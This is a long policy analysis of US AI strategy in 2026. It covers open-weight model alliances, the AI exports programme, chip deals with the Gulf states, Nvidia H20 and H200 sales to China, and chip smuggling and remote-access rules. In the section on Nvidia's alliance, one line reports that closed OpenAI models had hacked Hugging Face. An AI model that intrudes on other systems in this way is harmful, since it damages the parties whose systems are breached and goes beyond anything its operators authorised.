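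Distillation weakens the case for keeping models closed, because it lets rivals copy some of a closed model's abilities through its ordinary online service. The committees write that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs on a large scale. Still, a closed model's developer can shut down fraudulent accounts, so rivals gain the abilities of closed models more slowly than those of open ones.

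### Nvidia's alliance and Anthropic's absence

On Friday 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of others signed a letter supporting open-weight AI. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend even though both mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not.

On the Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 founding companies. Defense One's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance* (2026) reports the members' argument that open models help cybersecurity, let users adapt the controls to their own needs, and avoid a single point of failure. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says that defenders need both open and closed frontier models, and that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions, logs and guardrails.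 The alliance asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", as Semafor reported, and warned that blanket restrictions would concentrate power in a few closed providers.

The alliance included Hugging Face, which closed models from OpenAI had recently hacked. The hack supports part of the alliance's argument, since keeping the weights secret did not prevent it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all absent from the alliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Anthropic was therefore alone only in refusing to sign the letter.

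The companies' positions mostly match their business interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and benefits when more companies run their own. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when a free one is nearly as good. It also has a more principled reason for not signing the letter, because how it handles its best hacking models depends on knowing who the users are. OpenAI handles its own similarly and signed anyway, but three weeks later its president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills near the frontier.

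The signatories don't deny the danger. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, written by a signatory, refers to "the real risks of open weights". The practical disagreement is over whether developers should stop releasing weights once models reach a certain level of ability. The alliance doesn't settle that question by referring to "blanket restrictions".

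### From testing Chinese models to discouraging them

The administration has not withdrawn its support for American open models, and the measures it considered in 2026 would not limit what American developers release. Its position on Chinese models has changed more. In 2025 the plan called only for testing Chinese models and, where appropriate, publishing the results. A year later, officials were looking for ways to stop American companies from using them.

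Kimi's rapid rise prompted one round of discussions in July 2026, when officials considered regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings as alternatives to a ban, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which cites Axios. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. The list mainly restricts what Americans may sell to a company, though the article describes listing as a way to block American access to the laboratories' technology. Z.ai is on the list, and anyone can still download its GLM models.

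The Treasury also threatened to sanction Chinese developers of open models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the day Nvidia launched its alliance. Sanctions would go much further than the plan and would take away some of the best open models available to the alliance's members. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

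By November the Treasury and the White House science office were considering a milder measure that would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Reuters' sources said the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, and it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two days later Garbarino and Moolenaar appealed for federal help, hours after Trump had returned from a friendly meeting with Xi in Shenzhen.

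A website notice would cost companies little but might not change much. The chief executive of Airbnb, the main example in the Reuters story, had told the public about Qwen a year earlier.

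## Exporting American AI to allies

Washington can discourage American companies from using Chinese AI, but it has no such influence over foreign companies and governments, so the White House wants to sell them American technology before China sells them its own. The plan's third pillar calls for selling the full AI stack to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance", a line that Axios' *White House releases AI Action Plan* (2025) quoted on launch day. The White House writes that failing to meet these countries' demand for American AI would be an "unforced error" and would send them to America's rivals.

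### The fear of dependence

A country that has built its hospitals, ports and tax office on one supplier's chips and software finds it slow and expensive to switch. The worry is that the supplier's government can then exploit that dependence, for instance by threatening to withhold spare parts or updates. If foreign buyers will take Chinese systems whenever they can't get American ones, each American sale both earns money and prevents a Chinese sale.

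Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) criticizes the administration's methods but accepts this reasoning. It warns that China could repeat its success with 5G equipment. China is promoting its AI in Southeast Asia and Latin America. It has too few chips to offer anything as advanced as the American stack, but it can combine the chips it exports with other digital infrastructure and state backing that American firms struggle to match.

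Some layers of the stack create much more dependence than others. A data centre lasts for years, and its owner trains staff and writes software for particular chips. Models are easier to replace, as Arbel and Tokson argued, and better access to American ones may not win customers back. On the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Most of those developers could have picked an American model on the same site, but they often preferred the cheaper Chinese ones.

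### Biden's limits by country

The Biden administration was also worried about China but adopted nearly the opposite policy. In January 2025, days before leaving office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the top tier had unlimited access to advanced American chips, the middle tier had limited access, and "countries of concern" had none. The Gulf states were in the middle tier. So were Poland and Estonia, and CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* notes that the rule restricted sales to these NATO members too.

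Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products, and gaining leverage for deals between governments. A middle-tier country that wanted more chips would have had to offer Washington something in return, such as better security.

The Trump administration announced on 12 May 2025 that it would scrap the rule, days before companies had to comply, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. Officials said blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers. In a Carnegie Endowment article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had recommended keeping the tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland more generously. They thought American companies would lose their foreign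 markets if controls were too strict, and that overly loose controls would waste the chance to bargain with countries that could side with either the US or China.

The better policy depends largely on how many good chips China can spare for export. If it can spare few, a country that Washington turns down has to wait, and Washington can demand major concessions in return for approval. If China has plenty, that country can buy from China instead, and the United States loses both the sale and its leverage. In 2025, China was closer to the first case. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), chip design was the only major ingredient of AI in which the United States had a monopoly. That advantage will shrink as Chinese production grows, which is a reason to sell soon but also to insist on strict security terms while buyers lack alternatives.

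### How the exports programme works

On the day he released the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated policy is to extend American leadership and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Like most of the plan, the order doesn't name China. The Commerce Department later excluded Chinese companies and technologies by name from the export programme, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

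The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Companies first form a consortium, a group that bids together under a lead company, or "anchor member". The consortium has to offer a full-stack package with five layers:

1. chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
2. systems for collecting and labelling data
3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
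5. applications for particular uses, such as farming or healthcare

The consortium also has to name the countries it wants to sell to, say who would build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help it wants. The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office.

American officials offer the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies from what the Commerce Department calls a menu, and buyers can order single layers. The sellers get faster export licence reviews, help from American diplomats, and referrals to federal lenders.

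Most of the money would come from two agencies. The Export-Import Bank can lend to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantee private banks' loans to them against default. The Development Finance Corporation can buy a share of a project and sells political risk insurance, which would pay out if, for example, a foreign government seized a data centre. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. The order cites the laws behind these tools, while the plan names the agencies in a passage quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*.

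None of this guarantees a loan. The order created no new fund, and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) says only that a package "may receive" these benefits.

### From 78 applications to 33 consortia

Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) warned in October that the government shutdown could delay the programme. The Commerce Department collected comments for the rest of the autumn. It opened the call for proposals on 1 April 2026, more than eight months after Trump signed the order, and closed it on 30 June.

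Companies submitted 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times as many as the department had expected, and that "this is a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that the Commerce and State departments had too few staff for this commercial diplomacy. When the Wilson Center finished its audit on 27 August, the government had not publicly named any priority packages.

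The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to IANS's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). By then the programme was called the American SI Exports Program, because another of Trump's executive orders had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use.

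Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, leads one of the consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, says the company is selling AI agents that run on its own models and other companies', with data management from Informatica, all on Salesforce's cloud system. The company says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

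That last detail illustrates the main objection in Just Security's June article, which is that federal help is useful only if it produces sales that would not have happened otherwise. A company with government customers in 30 countries may not need much help finding more. The first project that officials marketed as part of the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally with plenty of American suppliers. CNAS (2025) had similarly advised the Commerce Department to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

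The article traces the problem to the call for proposals, which let companies choose the target countries and gave them little idea of which ones mattered to Washington. The department said it would judge proposals by the "national interest" but did not define it, and it explained its four criteria in fewer than 70 words. Just Security proposes publishing a list of large countries that might otherwise commit to Chinese systems, and asking each applicant what exactly is blocking its deal.

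The article concedes that even a well-run programme would face two difficulties. Deals that depend on government support are also the most likely to fail as businesses, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are the ones that most want to buy from both sides.

The Commerce Department has since moved slightly toward what its critics wanted. On 30 November it was due to open a second track for "on-demand" consortia, which form around one foreign buyer's project and need to supply only the layers that buyer wants. Trump is also considering more direct support. He plans to name about a dozen AI companies "national champions" to help them expand overseas against Chinese competitors, according to a report covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*.

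### Pax Silica

The exports programme treats other countries as buyers, while Pax Silica, a partnership led by the State Department, also treats them as suppliers. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips. Japan's ambassador and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration in Washington on 11 December 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). The declaration on economic security sets up a group of partners for the "AI economy".

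The partnership held a summit in June 2026. In August the State Department started a programme under the Pax Silica name to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November, Israel, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar signed a further AI pact with Washington. Qatar signed a critical minerals deal at the same time, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). The United States had signed more than 28 minerals agreements by July, partly to reduce China's control over supply.

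A country like Japan, which makes machines and chemicals essential to chip factories, has more bargaining power in such a group than a country that only chooses from what it is offered. So far, most of the visible results are signed agreements, and it is too early to say whether they have moved any supply chains out of China.

### Chips for the Gulf

The largest deals have come from direct negotiations with the Gulf monarchies, not from the exports programme. Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, just after dropping Biden's rule, and announced a series of chip sales without disclosing many of the terms.

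Deliveries were slow because Biden-era rules still required a licence for each sale to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, the UAE's state-run AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). Each allotment is enough for one 100-megawatt data centre. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years.

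According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department reportedly held back these approvals until it had pressed the UAE to honour its promises to invest in the United States. It also attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The State Department hinted that it was still uneasy about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei.

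In July 2026 the administration dropped most of these safeguards for the UAE. It moved the country into the export category that covers longstanding NATO allies, so the Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced chips or have to meet the security conditions those licences contained. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other Middle Eastern state, including Israel, has this status.

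The UAE gained almost everything it had asked for, but the American gains are harder to identify. Chipmakers get a rich customer, and the UAE was playing an increasingly important part in American strategy towards Iran, according to Freifeld (2026), *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42, which would give Washington more oversight of it. But Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's relations with China or Russia. It also noted that the UAE's national security adviser had paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. Nobody has shown that the purchase affected the decision, but it makes the official reasons harder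 to accept without question.

The agreement with Qatar, announced on 23 November 2026, is stricter and clearer. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. If the chips use about as much power as those approved a year earlier, all 300,000 will need roughly 860 megawatts.

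The security terms cover who may access the chips, either physically or over a network. Operators also have to check who their customers are, and the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, will monitor compliance. Qatar gets a national AI industry with far more computing power than G42's first licence allowed. The United States gets chip sales worth tens of billions of dollars and keeps American companies in charge of up to two-thirds of the hardware. The department also links the deal to the economic partnership "worth at least $1.2 trillion" that Trump announced with Qatar in 2025, though that figure covers much more than AI.

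Senate Democrats objected that the 2025 Gulf deals would deprive American AI developers of scarce chips, CEPA reported. The objection is strong if winning the race means having the best models, because chips installed in Abu Dhabi can't be used to train models in Texas. It applies less to the larger part of the Qatar deal, where American companies will decide what to run on the chips.

Both governments may also have overestimated the Gulf as a place to build data centres. Iranian drones and missiles struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the war that began in February 2026, and Amazon's servers in the two countries were still offline in the summer. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States. Just Security's contributors calculated that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the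 United States if the war delayed construction by six months, raised building costs other than computers by a tenth, and added insurance costing 0.5 per cent of the investment each year.

### Computing power for China through a side door

For hawks, the worst outcome would be if exports meant to keep China out of the market ended up strengthening it. Chips can be smuggled out of a friendly country, or a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Gulf data centre over the internet and train its models there. American models on foreign servers could also be stolen, and a thief who copies the weights has the model for good. Just Security warned in August that the new rule for the UAE had removed the limits on remote access from China and left Washington less able to see or prevent theft.

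The administration answered part of this criticism in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", so it includes those in the UAE. Data centres that already have large Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future shipments. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks, which the bureau considers less dangerous.

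This restores one important limit on the UAE, but not the regular reporting that came with the old licences. The bureau now has to rely more on data centres and chip sellers to investigate their customers, including those that hide Chinese ownership.

Some hawks were confident from the start that exports could help more than they hurt. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) called the programme a strong opportunity for the United States to "cement its lead over China".

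### Customers or partners?

Many of the recipient countries were less enthusiastic. *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, criticized the White House for seeing the rest of the world as a market that either the United States or China would supply entirely. It described the offer to allies as a place in "dependent tech ecosystems" built on American AI. A contributor to the Atlantic Council called the export packages "novel and ambitious" but the plan's approach to partnerships "all sticks, few carrots".

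Many governments want "sovereign AI", which they control on their own territory and under their own laws. This wish can be strong even in close allies. France put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, spent years arguing about whether the American government could access the records, and eventually moved them to a French company. Just Security argues that a package officially endorsed by Washington will make such disputes worse, because the public will associate the seller with the administration.

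Nearly every country will depend on foreign suppliers for AI, because few can design advanced chips or train a frontier model. An ally that already relies on American aircraft and cloud services may well prefer an American supplier to a Chinese one. The menu also lets a government buy American chips and run its own models on them. But the White House argues against buying Chinese AI on the grounds that dependence gives the seller power, and a government such as Indonesia's can apply the same reasoning to the United States. Even the UAE is hedging, with its AI investment company MGX recently putting more money into a Paris data centre project led by the French AI company Mistral.

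Just Security suggests letting the foreign government write down what it needs, inviting several American companies to bid, and letting the buyer choose. That would give the buyer more control, and an American company would still make the sale.

The November rule on remote access, by contrast, makes some exports harder. It formally repealed Biden's tiers, which were never enforced, but added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal. The Commerce Department announced this on the same day it named the 33 consortia. Several of the five countries are in the regions where, according to Just Security, China is competing hardest.

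Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if they file certain reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs the US government's permission to fill its own data centre with Nvidia chips, while an American company building one in Malaysia does not. The exemption makes sense as a precaution against diversion, but it also makes it easier for Malaysia to rent AI from an American company than to build its own.

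## Chip sales to China

The plan calls denying AI computing power to foreign adversaries "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". In November 2026 the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. Yet for most of the previous sixteen months, it had been willing to let Nvidia sell some powerful chips directly to China.

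### What the plan proposes

In the chapters on export controls, which start on page 21, the White House first wants the Commerce Department and other agencies to explore using location checks on advanced chips to make sure that none are in "countries of concern". One method is to have a server send the chip a message and time the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other computer can answer for it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time. Signals in cables are slower, so the real limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres. The check can't locate a chip that is never connected to the internet, but if a chip doesn't reply, that is a reason to send an inspector.

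The plan also tells the Commerce Department to work with the intelligence agencies to find smuggled chips, and to inspect more buyers in countries where the department has no export control officer. It proposes new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restrict the most important complete machines, but a Chinese company can buy many of the parts and build its own. If allies sell China goods that American firms may not sell, the White House is prepared to use tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign goods made with American technology.

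The plan doesn't say which chips are too advanced to sell to China, so officials could approve a chip without contradicting the text as long as they could argue that it was not very advanced.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the Biden administration tightened its limits in October 2023. The Commerce Department rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), calculated as

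*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number*

Nvidia's H200, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The 2023 rule restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. The H20 was well under the limit. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for its own chips and analysts' estimates for the Ascend 910C, which is made by Nvidia's Chinese competitor Huawei.

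| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 |

The H20 scores low on TPP, which does not account for memory. Training a large model mostly takes arithmetic, whereas answering users' questions depends more on how fast a chip can fetch the model's parameters from memory. The H20 fetches them faster than the H100, a much more powerful chip that the US had kept out of China since 2022. Reasoning models have made fast memory more valuable, because they write long answers and because developers train them partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems.

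In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, flew to Beijing soon afterwards (Tam and Tam, 2025, *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*). The company expected to lose $5.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell. In June it dropped China from its financial forecasts. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that Washington might loosen the controls in a trade deal, in exchange for better access to Chinese rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need for magnets.

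On 14 July, nine days before the White House published the plan, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license H20 sales to China after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to the rare earths agreement, which is a separate issue from who is ahead in AI.

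In August, Trump added the condition that Nvidia and its rival AMD give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from chips sold to China under these licences. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had bargained him down. Lawyers objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export-control law forbids charging for licences. The payment was also hard to justify on security grounds, since it did not make the chips any less useful to Chinese laboratories. The government earned almost nothing from the deal, because Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

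### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

That same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling, or trying to smuggle, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s to China and other destinations. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said this mattered because "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology." His reason for prosecuting the smugglers was an equally good reason not to license the H200, though there was no legal contradiction, since the smugglers had broken the law as it stood.

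In January 2026 the Commerce Department set terms for selling advanced chips to China. It would consider licences case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, which includes Nvidia's H200 but excludes its Blackwell chips. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia had to show that the sales would not cause shortages for American customers, and it could sell China no more than half the volume it sold in the United States.

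Testing the chips in the United States also helped with the legal problem over export taxes. Because the chips passed through the country on their way from Taiwan, the government could collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes.

### Beijing says no

Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips in the summer of 2025. They summoned the company to discuss possible "backdoors" in the H20, which it denied, and warned state-linked firms against its products, according to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*. In September they banned another chip that Nvidia had made for China, after concluding that Chinese chips performed about as well and that there were enough of them, according to City AM's *Nvidia boss tells China 'We won't operate where we're not wanted'*.

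In October 2025 Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) quotes him as saying, "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea". He was criticising American policy, but by then the US government was willing to license the H20 and the Chinese government was rejecting it. A month later he acknowledged that any return was "up to China", according to Quartz's *Nvidia isn't going back to China anytime soon, CEO signals*.

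The H200 initially fared little better. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*), even though Washington was licensing a growing number of buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

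In August Beijing allowed the first deliveries, to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and other Hopper-generation chips to China in its latest quarter.

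On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would no longer sell the H200 in China. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company was under investigation over smuggled chips. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security. Its new chairman, Harvey Jones, said that security concerns were "making major changes in our marketplace", according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle. The administration had not withdrawn the licences, so the sales were still permitted at the end of the year.

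### Two arguments from the same race

Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of tools that doesn't work on Huawei's chips. Switching to Huawei means rewriting code and putting up with new bugs. Supporters of the sales argue that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, most will stay with CUDA, and Huawei will have fewer customers to pay for its next chip and help it fix the current one. David Sacks warned in July 2025 that profits from the Chinese market would also help Huawei compete everywhere else. Nvidia adds that its own profits pay for American research.

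Huang was still making part of this case in December 2026, after returning as chief executive. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) says that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. He adds that the United States should always get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. By that standard, the United States could sell China older chips in smaller numbers and still win.

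China has plenty of engineers and electricity but too few good chips, and hawks think each sale relieves the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In late July 2025, twenty security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick opposing the H20 decision. They called the chip a "potent accelerator" of China's frontier AI, mainly because of how fast it runs models.

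In 2025 Trump's advisers preferred to measure victory in the race by market share. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the banking committee, rejected that measure when he opened the December hearing, saying the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). If market share were the only measure, hawks would have to weigh each chip Nvidia sold in China against a sale lost by Huawei.

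### Facts that could decide between them

The effect of Nvidia's sales to China depends largely on whether Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. If it can, Nvidia's chips add to China's total supply, but if Huawei has unsold chips, Nvidia's sales take business from it.

Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm IDC later estimated that Huawei had shipped about 812,000. Part of the gap probably comes from Huawei's stockpile of chips that TSMC had made in Taiwan before the American authorities intervened. IDC also estimated that roughly 4 million AI chips were sold for servers in China in 2025, with Chinese makers supplying about 41 per cent and Nvidia about 55 per cent. Nvidia's share includes sales before the April block and is hard to reconcile with Huang's figure of zero.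 For 2026, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips.

Counting chips also overstates Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's, since Nvidia's chips are more powerful. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that all the AI chips Huawei made that year would have about 5 per cent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's. He expected this share to fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei should have no trouble selling all its chips, because it makes so few for such a large market.

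If ByteDance and Tencent alone bought their full allowances, they would get 200,000 H200s, which have the same combined TPP as about 264,000 of Huawei's 910Cs. That is more than two-fifths of the 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. This rough comparison excludes memory and networking. Beijing also wanted most of the chips kept abroad, though Chinese companies can use them there too.

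Supporters of the sales can reply that this counts only one year. If Huawei loses revenue and experience in 2026, its chips might be worse in 2029. But that would require Beijing to let Nvidia take Huawei's customers, which it has mostly refused to do. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on Nvidia's better hardware. The refusal also complicates the hawks' argument, because a government desperate for computing power might have been expected to take every chip on offer. Beijing may be accepting a shortage now to become independent later, or it may know that its companies can get Nvidia chips in other ways.

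The share of Chinese AI training done on Nvidia chips also matters, but nobody outside the companies can measure it well. Technopolis News reported in November 2026 that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell systems, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. In 2025, according to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but, after repeated failures, went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model.

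So China's best developers have kept using American technology despite few legal sales. This undermines Lutnick's argument for selling them chips to get them addicted, and supports the hawks' claim that the developers have no good substitute. But it also suggests that laboratories have been getting around the controls, which makes a ban less effective at slowing them.

The claim that chip sales to China pay for American research looks weak, because Nvidia did not need Chinese customers to fund its next chip. In the financial year to January 2026, its revenue rose by about 65 per cent to roughly $216 billion, even though it sold almost no AI chips to China under licence after April 2025.

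On balance, the evidence favours the case against selling chips to China for the next few years. There may still be a longer-term case for sales, but only if Beijing lets China become dependent on American chips, as supporters of the sales intend.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The Center for a New American Security estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have no sales figures and have to work from court cases, press reports and advertisements by Chinese resellers. Typically a company outside China orders the servers, receives them, and sends them on to China.

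The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Her ties to Jensen Huang led to his resignation.

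The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he could see both sides. If so, the administration put its trade truce ahead of enforcing export controls, which is hard to reconcile with the plan.

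Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written statement, he said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, to his knowledge, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it suspected of diverting them. He also described Fleet Intelligence, software Nvidia developed to help detect smuggling, but said no company could stop smuggling alone.

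A Chinese company that can rent chips doesn't have to smuggle them. The November rule on remote access defines a "significant" amount of computing power as more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or a linked group, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. For comparison, DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with a combined TPP of about 32 million. A company could stay under the limit by splitting its work among unconnected data centres, but training one large model that way is difficult.

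The Chinese market for rented chips may be much bigger than the market for legal direct sales. Technopolis News reported that the investment bank Jefferies expected the new rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year. The lower figure is more than four times what Nvidia would have earned annually from direct sales to China at its latest pace. Some of the lost revenue would come from South-East Asian customers with no Chinese clients, so the estimate is only a rough guide to Chinese demand.

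The Commerce Department's announcement of the rule was also unusual. The press release from its export control bureau (BIS, 2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. By the end of November, the department had also restricted seven Asian companies, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

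### Congress tries to take over

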